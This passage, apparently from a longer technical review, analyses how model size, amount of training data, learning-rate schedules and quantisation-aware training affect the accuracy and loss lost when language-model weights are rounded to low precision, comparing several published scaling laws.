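The GPTQ figures differ by two or three points from those in the first table, which gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the details of the test. The larger model loses a quarter to almost a half less than the smaller one under every method, but in percentage points this advantage is large only with round-to-nearest, the crudest method. Switching the 8-billion-parameter model from round-to-nearest to SPQR gains 53 points, twice the gain from using the larger model, which has six billion more parameters.

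### Two fitted laws

Engineers can also keep part of a model in high precision. Cao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Mixed Quantization*, asked how large a share of a model they could round before the loss gap became too big. They used 17 models with 60 million to 14 billion parameters. In their main experiments they converted between 50% and 97.5% of each model to 4-bit integers, weights and activations alike, and left the rest in BF16. For each share they tried 100 random choices of which parts to round and kept the best. The results fitted the formula

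loss gap = C × e^(A·r) × N^(−γ) × (g + k)^c

where r is the share in low precision, N the number of parameters and g the group size. The other letters are fitted constants. If the permitted gap and the group size are fixed, the formula gives

r = (γ/A) × ln N + constant

Each doubling of a model's size therefore allows the same additional share of its numbers to be stored in low precision, until the whole model is in 4 bits. With a low-precision share of r, the average precision is 16 − 12r bits, so every ten percentage points added to the share save 1.2 bits. In this form, the claim about larger models holds in its second sense, that they need fewer bits for the same tolerable gap.

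The fit explained 98% of the variation in the main results. Cao and colleagues trained the five smallest models themselves and scaled the amount of data to model size, so among those five, the larger models were not less heavily trained for their size.

The law can't predict results at untested precisions, because its fitted constants changed completely when the low-precision format went from 4 bits to 2. Its best-known prediction is that models beyond 70 billion parameters could have more than 90% of the model in 4 bits with a loss gap below 0.5. Cao and colleagues extrapolated this from their own models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. A gap of 0.5 is also large, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. In the optical simulations, a model with a 5-bit output was already broken at a gap of 0.4.

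The second law separates kinds of ability. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, applied GPTQ to six OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They combined four precisions, four group sizes and four amounts of calibration data, which made 384 settings in all. They fitted

accuracy = C × N^α × (log₂ S)^β × G^γ × (log₂ B)^δ

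where S is the number of calibration samples, G the group size and B the bits per weight including scale factors. They fitted it separately to memorisation, the recall of facts, and to utilisation, the use of knowledge in common-sense and science questions:

| | Exponent for model size (α) | Exponent for bits (δ) | Exponent for calibration data (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
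| Utilisation | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Under these exponents, going from 4 bits to 3 lowers memorisation accuracy by about 17% and utilisation accuracy by about 6%. Fact recall loses more accuracy, which agrees with the Qwen3 results for small models.

The formula multiplies its factors, so at a given precision it predicts the same percentage loss for a model of 125 million parameters as for one of 13 billion. This assumes that size and precision act independently, so the formula cannot be used to test whether they do. It also implies a 27% loss of memorisation accuracy between 8 bits and 4, a range in which most other measurements show little damage except in the smallest models. As precision falls, the real curve is flat at first and then drops steeply, but the formula smooths out the drop.

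A separate fit to the 2-bit results offers a rough check. If larger models lost much less accuracy from coarse rounding, accuracy should rise much faster with size at 2 bits than on average over all precisions. The exponent for size was 0.109 at 2 bits and 0.102 overall, so a hundredfold increase in size would raise accuracy only about 3% more at 2 bits than overall. This is weak evidence, because guessing puts a floor under accuracy and so lowers both exponents, but it agrees with the parallel curves of Dettmers and Zettlemoyer. Group size mattered far more at 2 bits than at other precisions. Cutting it from 1,024 to 32 raised the predicted accuracy by 37%.

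### Recent comparisons with mixed results

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) tests small Gemma and Qwen models, which might run on local devices, in many languages at 4 bits. Models with about 2 billion parameters lost 5.76 percentage points of accuracy on average, and those with about 4 billion lost 4.10. The difference is statistically significant but modest.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on small decisions that AI agents make, such as approving a shell command or choosing what to store in memory. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ. Among other measures, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which for shell commands is the probability that a model rates a random dangerous command as riskier than a random safe one, with 0.5 being chance.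 The loss in AUROC from rounding varied widely at 0.6 billion parameters and had almost disappeared by 8 billion.

The decisions themselves tell a different story:

| Measure | Model | 16-bit | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, shell commands | 4B | 0.895 | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.830 |
| | 8B | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Dangerous commands approved | 4B | 41% | 40% | 31% | 89% |
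| | 8B | 46% | 59% | 70% | 60% |
| F1 score, what to store in memory | 4B | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.623 | 0.586 |
| | 8B | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.606 | 0.460 |

The F1 score combines the share of the right items that a model stores with the share of its stored items that are right. The 8-billion-parameter model still ranked commands almost perfectly after rounding, but its threshold for approving them shifted, and it let more of the dangerous ones through. Under all three methods, it lost more on the memory task than the 4-billion-parameter model did. Whether the 4-bit penalty disappears by 8 billion parameters thus depends on whether a developer can readjust the threshold. The shell-command test had only 301 items, and these results cover a single model family.

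*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares Transformers with and without residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. Two of its standard models, which have these connections, share a depth of 24 layers and a training protocol. One has a width of 768 and 194 million parameters, and the other has a width of 1,536 and 730 million. When weights were rounded to 8 bits and activations to between 16 and 4 bits, the wider model suffered the greater penalty. This is a direct counterexample to the averaging argument, which predicts a smaller penalty when width doubles at fixed depth. The result comes from only one pair of models, trained with one uncommon optimiser, but no difference in architecture or training recipe can explain it.

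*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compares 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on five Bangla benchmarks. At 8 bits, Qwen and Llama lost at most 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, fell from 44.0% to 18.8% on common-sense questions and from 58.4% to 26.8% on elementary science.

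These scores look more like the result of a broken model than of rounding. The 8-bit GPT-OSS-20B performed at about the level of chance on all five benchmarks. Guessing gives 20% on the common-sense test, which has five answer choices, and 25% on the science test, which has four. The model's reading-comprehension score fell only from 53.9% to 50.9% because the 16-bit version was already barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Rounding to 8 bits did no measurable damage to any of the Qwen3 models, even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters.

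Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS-20B was also the only model in the GGUF file format and the only one without a GPTQ version, and that the calibration data behind its 8-bit version are undocumented. The name of that version, gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16, suggests that it came from a separately fine-tuned model, in which case the comparison mixes the effects of fine-tuning and rounding. The result shows that 8-bit versions of large models can fail badly, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of size.

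### What released models cannot separate

The Bangla study is an extreme case of a problem that affects nearly all of this evidence. Small and large models from the same company rarely differ only in the number of parameters. They may also differ in training data, training recipe, later fine-tuning and architecture, and any of these can affect how much rounding harms a model. For example, the four Llama models that Ayadi and colleagues compared by size come from two releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.2.

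The differences between model families show how much these other factors matter. Zhou and colleagues applied GPTQ at 3 bits to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B kept 89.1% of its score, Qwen3-8B 83.3%, Qwen2.5-7B 82.3%, Llama-2-7B 81.6% and Llama-3-8B 67.5%. This 22-point spread at nearly constant size is wider than the 15-point gain from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B. Llama-3-8B also did much worse than Llama-2-7B despite being slightly larger. If all these models were plotted by size, the trend could depend largely on which families were included.

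Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences, and the gains within Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 are too large to dismiss. But one developer made all five sizes of Qwen3, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024) describe the quality of models after compression as "highly unpredictable" in *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models*. They had more success predicting it from the shape of the loss around a model's trained weights, which varies from model to model.

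Training data pose the hardest problem for comparing finished models, because they can vary systematically with model size. When a developer trains a whole family of models on the same text, the larger ones get fewer tokens per parameter, and comparing the finished models does not separate the effect of this lighter training from a benefit of size.

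## Separating model size from the amount of training data

Larger models may lose less accuracy at low precision because of their size or because they were trained on less data relative to their size. Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary model size and training data independently. Developers usually train bigger models on more text, and only a benefit of size would remain when they do.

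### The RoBERTa check

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li and colleagues tested the two explanations on RoBERTa. They took copies saved at different points in pretraining, such as after 3 and 6 passes through the text, and fine-tuned each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then rounded each copy's weights to 4 bits.

Li and colleagues found that rounding lowered accuracy a great deal in small models and only a little in large ones, and that the drop was about the same however long a model had been pretrained. They concluded that size determines how well a model tolerates rounding and that the length of pretraining hardly matters. Two later groups measured loss instead of accuracy and found that the damage from rounding grows steadily with the amount of training data.

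### A law fitted to small models

Kumar and colleagues trained models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which gave them between about 7 and 900 tokens per parameter. They trained these models in 16 bits and rounded the weights with GPTQ to between 3 and 6 bits. At every size the loss gap grew with the amount of data. For the same data, larger models had smaller gaps. The fitted law, which explains 97% of the variation, is

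δ = C × (D^γD / N^γN) × e^(−P/γ)

where δ is the loss gap, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding. The fitted exponents are γD = 0.507 and γN = 0.344, and γ is 0.591. Doubling the data multiplies the gap by 1.42, doubling the parameters divides it by 1.27, and each extra bit divides it by about 5.4. Two other rounding methods, AWQ and round-to-nearest, produced the same pattern with slightly different constants.

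Kumar and colleagues regard the two exponents as similar, and so describe the gap as depending roughly on tokens per parameter. If the exponents were equal, models with the same number of tokens per parameter would have the same gap, and size would have no effect of its own. They are not quite equal, which is easier to see after rearranging the law:

D^γD / N^γN = (D/N)^γD × N^(γD − γN)

At a constant number of tokens per parameter, the gap grows as N^0.16, so larger models do slightly worse than smaller ones.

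The law also implies that more pretraining can eventually make the rounded model worse. Extra tokens lower the 16-bit loss by smaller and smaller amounts, while the gap keeps growing. The two effects balance when

βB / D^(β+1) = γD × C × e^(−P/γ) × D^(γD−1) / N^γN

where B and β come from the standard scaling law. Solving for D gives the critical amount of data:

D_crit = (βB × N^γN × e^(P/γ) / (γD × C))^(1/(γD+β))

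With the fitted constants, γD + β is almost 1, so each extra bit multiplies the critical amount of training data by about 5.4, while ten times as many parameters multiplies it by only 2.2. A developer who increases training data in proportion to model size will therefore move closer to the critical point.

In the experiments, more training data eventually raised the 30-million-parameter model's loss after rounding. The larger models had fewer tokens per parameter and were still improving, though more slowly than at 16 bits. Kumar and colleagues calculate that at 8 bits the critical amount of data is unrealistically large. For models with far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect the effect to matter at about 5 bits and to dominate below that.

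### A law fitted to Pythia

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar result with much larger models. They used Pythia, an open family whose developers saved checkpoints, or copies of each model, throughout training. They took 20 checkpoints at each of six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, after between 1 billion and 206 billion tokens. They rounded these with GPTQ to 2, 3 and 4 bits and measured the loss on 1,000 web texts. The joint fit was

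Δ = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where Δ is the loss gap. The exponent for data is close to that of Kumar and colleagues, although the largest Pythia model is more than 50 times the size of their largest.

Ouyang and colleagues produced over 1,500 rounded models, but the main fit uses 120 checkpoints from six training runs, so it contains less independent evidence than a reader might expect from the total. Its main strength is that it includes every model size at the same token counts, so model size and the amount of training data vary separately.

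Several checks support the general form of the law. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia text gave almost the same gaps as web text, and AWQ and a third method, bitsandbytes, gave similar trends to GPTQ. The law also fitted the Spectra family of models, but these had all trained on 300 billion tokens, so this fit could not be used to test the effect of the amount of data. Ouyang and colleagues refitted the constants for Llama and Qwen models, so their results support the form of the law but not its particular constants.

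### Ten times the parameters, with and without more data

Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text. Under the Pythia law, the gap is multiplied by 10^(−0.2261), or 0.59, which is a cut of about 41%. If the developer would rather save bits and keep the gap of the smaller model at 4 bits, the required precision is

P = 4 × 10^(−0.2261/5.4967) ≈ 3.64

so the larger model saves about 0.36 bit. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, the gap doubles, and holding it constant takes about 4.5 bits. The same calculation under both laws gives:

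| Change from a model at 4 bits | Gap, Kumar and colleagues | Bits to hold the gap | Gap, Ouyang and colleagues | Bits to hold the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× parameters, one tenth of the data | ×0.14 | 2.8 | ×0.18 | 2.9 |
| 10× parameters, same data | ×0.45 | 3.5 | ×0.59 | 3.6 |
| 10× parameters, 10× data | ×1.46 | 4.2 | ×1.99 | 4.5 |
| Same parameters, 10× data | ×3.21 | 4.7 | ×3.35 | 5.0 |

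The top row compares models trained with the same amount of computing. In this comparison, a model ten times larger appears to need one fewer bit of precision, but more than half of that reduction comes from training on less data.

With the training data held constant, going from 4 bits to 3 would take a model about 140 times larger under the law of Kumar and colleagues and about 1,100 times larger under the Pythia law. The Qwen3 benchmarks suggested a factor of only about five. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because the share of a benchmark score kept after rounding can't be converted directly into a loss gap.

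The ratio of the two exponents determines how fast data can grow before the benefit of size disappears. A model ten times larger can be trained on up to 4.8 times as much data under one law, or 2.7 times under the other, before its gap exceeds the smaller model's. Under the standard scaling law with equal exponents, it would be trained on ten times as much data, which is above both limits.

The exponents vary with the rounding method and the range of bits, but the data exponent is larger than the size exponent in every published fit from the two groups:

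| Fit | Data exponent | Size exponent | Gap after 10× parameters and 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, GPTQ, 3 to 6 bits | 0.51 | 0.34 | ×1.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPTQ, all precisions | 0.53 | 0.23 | ×1.99 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPTQ, 4 bits only | 0.66 | 0.38 | ×1.87 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, AWQ, 4 bits only | 0.60 | 0.40 | ×1.57 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, bitsandbytes, 4 bits only | 0.57 | 0.28 | ×1.95 |

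The choice of fit matters more for absolute numbers. Ouyang and colleagues list how many training tokens would bring models of various sizes to a given gap, and they appear to use a separate fit for each precision. At 4 bits, for example, the listed gap rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the data grow 1.86 times, which matches the 4-bit exponent of 0.66 and not the joint exponent of 0.53. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches a gap of 0.2 at about 17 trillion tokens in the list, but at about 10 trillion under the joint law. With either fit, more data widens the gap and more parameters narrow it.

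More training data might also help explain why Llama-3-8B tolerated 3-bit rounding worse than Llama-2-7B. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Under their joint law, that difference would make Llama 3's gap about 2.8 times as large as Llama 2's. The observed difference is in the predicted direction, but Meta changed other things between the two releases, so this one comparison cannot confirm the size of the effect.

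### Why heavier training might make rounding worse

Ouyang and colleagues base their explanation on how much weights change during training. Early on, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work across a range of weight values, and a rounding error may fall within that range. Late in training, many weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding to a few bits pushes them well outside their recent range.

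This account is plausible but incomplete. Weights can also stop changing because training takes smaller steps, which alone does not show that the loss has become more sensitive to them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training stores more information in each weight, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. They also speculate that features learned late depend on features learned early, so damage to the early ones would also affect the later ones.

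*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a similar pattern for fine-tuning, which also changes the weights. Longer pretraining kept improving the original models, but past a certain point it made them worse after fine-tuning. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move the weights reduced the harm but also limited what the models could learn.

Training can also make models more robust to rounding. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded both the trained weights and the random starting weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. The relative error in the weights was almost the same in both cases, but the error in the final layer's output was 5.5 times larger in the random model. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3, the untrained model's error was 20 times that of the trained one. In trained models, the error that a layer adds tends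 to oppose the error it receives, and this cancellation develops during pretraining.

This result is still compatible with a growing loss gap. An untrained model's predictions are close to random, so rounding can hardly make them worse, however large the internal errors. Once the model is trained, its predictions are accurate and rounding can degrade them. The comparison covers only the beginning and end of training, so it doesn't show whether tolerance continues to improve or begins to decline in the late stages that matter most for the two laws.

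### The learning rate as a third factor

The main challenge to the laws concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run so the weights can settle, and this last phase may determine how well the finished model tolerates rounding.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied hundreds of training checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the gap between the rounded and 16-bit losses as a percentage of the 16-bit loss. The clearest case was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Its gap rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for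 trillions of tokens. When the learning rate finally fell, the gap rose far above its earlier levels, even though the 16-bit loss improved. In the OLMo2 family, the gap rose slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then jumped during a short, steep final decline in the learning rate.

They then trained their own models to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and, after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, branched off shorter runs in which the rate declined at the end. The full run used 100 billion tokens. The finished models all had similar 4-bit gaps, although both laws predict that the gap should roughly triple over that range.

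In a direct replication of Kumar and colleagues' setup, the effect of more training data on the gap depended on the learning-rate schedule. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, the gap grew with data as the law predicts. With a constant rate followed by a quick decline, the gap grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. The second schedule also gave a lower 16-bit loss, so it reduced the gap without making the model worse.

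Kumar and colleagues had tested their smallest model with a schedule that lowered the learning rate linearly, and still found that the gap grew with data. The learning rate declined throughout training under this schedule too, so the test rules out the shape of the cosine curve as the cause, but not the decline itself.

The Pythia results have a different weakness. Ouyang and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 98,000 steps of 143,000-step runs, so checkpoints trained on more tokens were also further along the learning-rate schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues warn against treating such checkpoints as finished models. They exclude the end of the run, when a final decline in the learning rate could widen the gap sharply, as it did in SmolLM3.

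Other training choices also changed how much rounding raised the loss, even with the same amount of data. Rounding raised the loss less in a run with a peak learning rate of 0.003 than in one with a peak of 0.001, though their 16-bit losses were similar. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, but less. Averaging recent checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a worse 16-bit model than lowering the learning rate did, but at 3 bits the averaged model beat every model whose learning rate had declined.

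Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link these findings to the shape of the loss around the final weights. With a small learning rate, successive checkpoints lie close together, much as Ouyang and colleagues observed. Rounding also moves the weights less, but the loss rises so much more steeply around them that the rounded model still does worse. Measures of this steepness stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell. This timing fits their explanation but does not prove that steepness causes the damage.

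The schedule could reverse the result for models that grow in both size and data. Under either law, when both grow tenfold, the gap is multiplied by 10^(data exponent − size exponent). If the data exponent is zero, as the 160-million-parameter runs suggest, and the size exponent stays as fitted, the gap falls by 41% to 55% instead of rising. Larger models would then need less precision even when developers scale up the data. The 70-million-parameter runs suggest an intermediate result, since data still had some effect. The combined effect remains uncertain because Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not fit a size exponent under their preferred schedule. They also varied the amount of data only in models with at most 160 million parameters, a two-hundredth the size of the largest open model they followed. They did, however, repeat the comparison of peak learning rates on the 7-billion-parameter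 OLMo2, with 300 billion tokens.

### Why the RoBERTa check may have missed the effect of training

The RoBERTa result does not necessarily conflict with the two laws, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy on a task with three possible answers, which is less sensitive than loss. If rounding makes a model less confident but does not change its top answer, loss rises while accuracy stays the same. A moderate effect of training could easily go unnoticed in accuracy scores, especially next to the large drops in the small models.

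The range of training data was also limited. Li and colleagues had about 3.4 billion words of text and took their checkpoints after several passes through it, so more pretraining meant repeating the same text. Ouyang and colleagues left out the later Pythia checkpoints to avoid repeated data. Even if a repeated token counted as much as a new one, going from 3 passes to 6 would raise the loss gap by only 44% under the Pythia law.

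Fine-tuning could have hidden any remaining effect of pretraining by leaving all the RoBERTa checkpoints in a similar state. Each checkpoint went through the same fine-tuning on the same task before rounding, and later stages of training can considerably change how much rounding a model tolerates. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the 3-bit gap, a stage that added reasoning data increased it, and further fine-tuning reduced it again.

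Li and colleagues' conclusion may still hold for the modest model they fine-tuned for one classification task. But their check cannot show that training data does not affect the loss of a general language model, which is the quantity in the two laws.

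## Experiments that train models in low precision

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a model that was trained without rounding. Under both laws fitted to such models, the loss gap from full precision widens when parameters and data grow together. A model trained with rounding can adapt to it, and in one large set of controlled runs, the gap for models trained this way narrowed as parameters and data grew together.

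### How a model trains with rounded weights

Each training step usually changes a weight by far less than the gap between two neighbouring 4-bit values. Quantisation-aware training therefore applies the updates to a high-precision copy of the weights and rounds that copy again at every step.

Suppose a weight is 0.340, the scale factor is 0.1 and each update adds 0.004. The model first computes with the rounded weight, 0.3. After three updates the high-precision weight is 0.352, so the model computes with 0.4. If the program kept only the rounded weight, each update would take it from 0.300 to 0.304, which rounds back to 0.3, so the weight would never change.

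Updating the high-precision copy relies on an approximation, because the program computes the gradient for the rounded weights. Rounding is a staircase function, flat almost everywhere, so its exact derivative is zero and no gradient would reach the high-precision weight. The usual remedy, called the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it left the number unchanged. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, write it as

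weight used = w + stop(Q(w) − w)

where w is the high-precision weight, Q(w) is its rounded version, and "stop" marks a term that the program treats as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass the two w's cancel and leave Q(w). In the backward pass only the first w counts.

The approximation is worst for numbers that rounding moves a long way, such as clipped outliers. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore ignores the gradient wherever the rounding error exceeds half the distance between neighbouring values. It also rotates weights and activations with a Hadamard matrix before rounding, to spread out the outliers. To test the method, the paper compares the gradients of a 30-million-parameter model trained in 8 bits with those the same model produces when its activations are left unrounded. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same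 way, was at least 0.8 even in the deeper layers. With the plain straight-through estimator, it was low and erratic.

Kumar and colleagues trained models in various precisions and then rounded their weights further. The extra rounding degraded models less if they had been trained in fewer bits. A weaker effect partly offset this, because low-precision training also reduces a model's capacity, and rounding degrades a model with less capacity more when both are trained on the same data.

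### A scaling law for 4-bit training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, trained Llama-style models of 74, 145, 297 and 595 million parameters on 10, 20, 50 and 100 billion tokens each, so that size and data varied independently. They used 4-bit integers in the forward pass, quantized in groups ranging from 32 numbers to a whole weight channel or token vector. They repeated the experiment with only the weights, and then only the activations, in 4 bits. In total, they did 268 runs using 276,000 GPU-hours. They compared each model's loss with that of a separate 16-bit model trained on the same data.

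With both weights and activations in 4 bits, the gap fell by an average of 34% from the smallest model to the largest, and rose by an average of 22% between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues fitted

gap = k × D^γD × (log₂ G)^γG / N^γN

where G is the group size, and k and the exponents are fitted constants. The last column below follows from the exponents:

| Rounded to 4 bits | Data exponent γD | Size exponent γN | Group-size exponent γG | Gap after 10× parameters and 10× data |
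|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | 0.0745 | 0.2186 | 0.7779 | ×0.72 |
| Weights only | 0.1610 | 0.3589 | 0.3533 | ×0.63 |
| Activations only | 0.0331 | 0.1816 | 0.9812 | ×0.71 |

Increasing both parameters and data tenfold shrinks the gap by about 28% in this fit, whereas it grows by 46% and 99% in the main fits of the post-training laws. The size exponent is close to the Pythia law's 0.2261, so the difference comes from the data exponent, which is about a seventh of its post-training value. More data still widens the gap, but slowly enough that the 4-bit model's final loss keeps falling.

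The fit to the 4-bit models uses 80 runs and differs from the measured gaps by 4.7% on average. It also predicted the losses of 973-million-parameter models trained on 100 and 200 billion tokens, although these models are only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit. All the runs used a cosine learning-rate schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the post-training gap grew with data under that schedule but stopped growing under another, so even the small data exponent may partly reflect the schedule. The gap of a 145-million-parameter model stayed nearly constant as the peak learning rate rose from 0.0005 to 0.004.

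Model size and the amount of training data affected the error from rounding weights more than the error from rounding activations. From the smallest model to the largest, the error from rounding weights alone fell by 51%, and the error from rounding activations alone fell by 34%. Training on ten times as much data raised the weight error by 43% and the activation error by 12%. With both weights and activations in 4 bits, the error was about 0.906 times the sum of the separate errors. At a group size of 32, the activation error was 1.67 times the weight error at 100 tokens per parameter and 1.20 times at 1,000.

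Most of the activation problem comes from the input to the second matrix of the feed-forward block, where outliers persist even after training with rounding. Keeping that input in 8 bits cut the gap by 20.5% at a group size of 32 and by 42.9% at 256. At a group size of 256, a designer could gain more from this exception than from the eightfold increase in model size. At 32, the exception could give about half the gain of the larger model.

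### Why a smaller gap need not mean fewer bits

A shrinking loss gap looks like direct support for the claim, but part of the shrinkage has nothing to do with rounding. Under the standard scaling law, each parameter simply matters less to a large model. The effective parameter count separates the two effects. If a 4-bit model with N parameters performs like a 16-bit model with s × N parameters, then s is its effective share, and

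gap = A/(sN)^α − A/N^α = (A/N^α) × (s^(−α) − 1)

If s is the same at every size, the bracket on the right is a constant and the gap still falls as 1/N^α.

The constants that Chen and colleagues published allow a check. The figures below are a calculation from their fit, for a group size of 128 and 100 billion training tokens, with α at 0.3022:

| | 74 million parameters | 594 million parameters |
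|---|---|---|
| Gap from the fitted law | 0.090 | 0.057 |
| Effective share of parameters | 75% | 71% |
| Gap if the share had stayed at 75% | 0.090 | 0.048 |

The gap falls by 37%, but it would have to fall by 47% to keep the share constant. The small model needs about 33% more parameters to make up for its 4-bit arithmetic, and the larger one needs about 40% more. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the share falls further, because the gap would have to halve to keep the share constant, and under the law it shrinks by only 28%.

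This result depends on α, which different groups estimate differently. The effective share declines with model size whenever α is larger than the gap's size exponent of 0.2186. Both the 0.30 used here and the 0.50 that Kumar and colleagues fitted are larger, so the direction of the result is fairly safe, but the size of the decline is uncertain. For weight rounding alone, the size exponent is 0.3589, which is above the 0.30 used here, and the effective share is 87% for the small model and 88% for the large one. At fixed data, then, larger models tolerate 4-bit weights about as well as small ones do, but tolerate 4-bit activations somewhat less well.

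Chen and colleagues use the share to compare precisions. They assume that 8-bit arithmetic loses nothing and uses twice the resources of 4-bit arithmetic, so 4 bits is the better choice as long as the share exceeds 50%. The share stays above 50% throughout the range they consider, but the margin narrows as models grow. If larger models needed less precision in the budget sense, the margin would widen.

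### The best precision for a fixed budget

Kumar and colleagues put the effective parameter count into a full model of training cost. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters with weights, activations and the keys and values of attention each rounded to between 3 and 12 bits. The three kinds of rounding acted almost independently, and each multiplied the effective count by a factor that approaches 1 as precision rises. With all three at the same precision P, the law simplifies to

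N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a fitted constant. They take training cost C as proportional to N × D × P, which assumes that halving the bits halves the cost. Real chips save somewhat less.

The best precision follows from a short argument. Choose any effective count M, which takes N = M/s parameters. The budget then pays for a number of tokens proportional to

D = (C/M) × (s/P)

so the best precision is the one with the largest share per bit, s/P, whatever the budget. With the fitted constants, that is 7 to 8 bits. Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction by training models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters at equal cost, in floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits, and the lowest loss again came near 7 to 8 bits.

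The test confirms where the optimum lies at that scale. It is much weaker evidence about whether the optimum stays the same as budgets grow, because the law assumes that s depends on precision alone. The calculation above suggests that the share at 4 bits falls as models and data grow, in which case the best precision would gradually rise.

The optimum also depends on how well the training method handles coarse numbers. Panferov and colleagues used their method to train models of 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, with weights and activations both in 1 to 8 bits. Their law has one fitted share for each precision. The table sets these shares beside those implied by the constants of Kumar and colleagues, which are calculations. "Value per bit" is the share divided by the number of bits, relative to 16-bit training:

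| Precision | Share, Kumar and colleagues | Value per bit | Share, Panferov and colleagues | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 8 bits | 83% | 1.7 | 102% | 2.0 |
| 4 bits | 19% | 0.8 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 3 bits | unstable training | – | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 bits | – | – | 16% | 1.3 |
| 1 bit | – | – | 2% | 0.3 |

With better methods, the best precision fell from 7 or 8 bits to about 4 at the same model size. Chen and colleagues trace much of the difference to group size, the number of values that share a scale factor. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale factor for a whole block of activations, including outliers. When Chen and colleagues tried this on a 145-million-parameter model, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.24, several times the increase they saw with small groups.

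The shares also show how a larger model can appear to need fewer bits without being any more tolerant of low precision. Suppose that every model, large or small, keeps 70% of its parameters effective at 4 bits and 43% at 3 bits. With α at 0.30, a model 22 times larger has the same loss gap at 3 bits as the smaller one has at 4. A designer working to a fixed loss gap would conclude that the larger model needs one bit fewer. But at either size, training at 3 bits wastes more than half the parameters, and 4 bits remains the better use of the budget.

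### When the best precision depends on scale

A company may want to train models of several set sizes on the same text. Kumar and colleagues show that when model size is fixed, the best training precision rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens per parameter. More bits are then the only way to give a heavily trained model more capacity. The optimum calculated from their fitted constants is about 8 bits at 30 tokens per parameter and about 12 bits at 600.

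In such a family, the largest model has the fewest tokens per parameter and can use the fewest bits, which fits the claim. But the formula gives a small and a large model the same precision if they have the same number of tokens per parameter, so the whole saving comes from training on fewer tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues also considered models that are rounded after training, with a budget for the memory needed to serve them. In that case the best precision rises with the logarithm of the budget, because the loss added by rounding would otherwise make up a growing share of the total.

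The law of Panferov and colleagues favours the claim in one respect, since it predicts that larger models need less training per parameter before 4 bits becomes the best precision. When precisions are compared at equal memory and training compute, the threshold is about 30 tokens per parameter for a 14 GB model (the size of 7 billion parameters in 16 bits) and falls below 20 for larger models. These predictions come from experiments on models of at most 800 million parameters, and they don't favour any precision below 4 bits.

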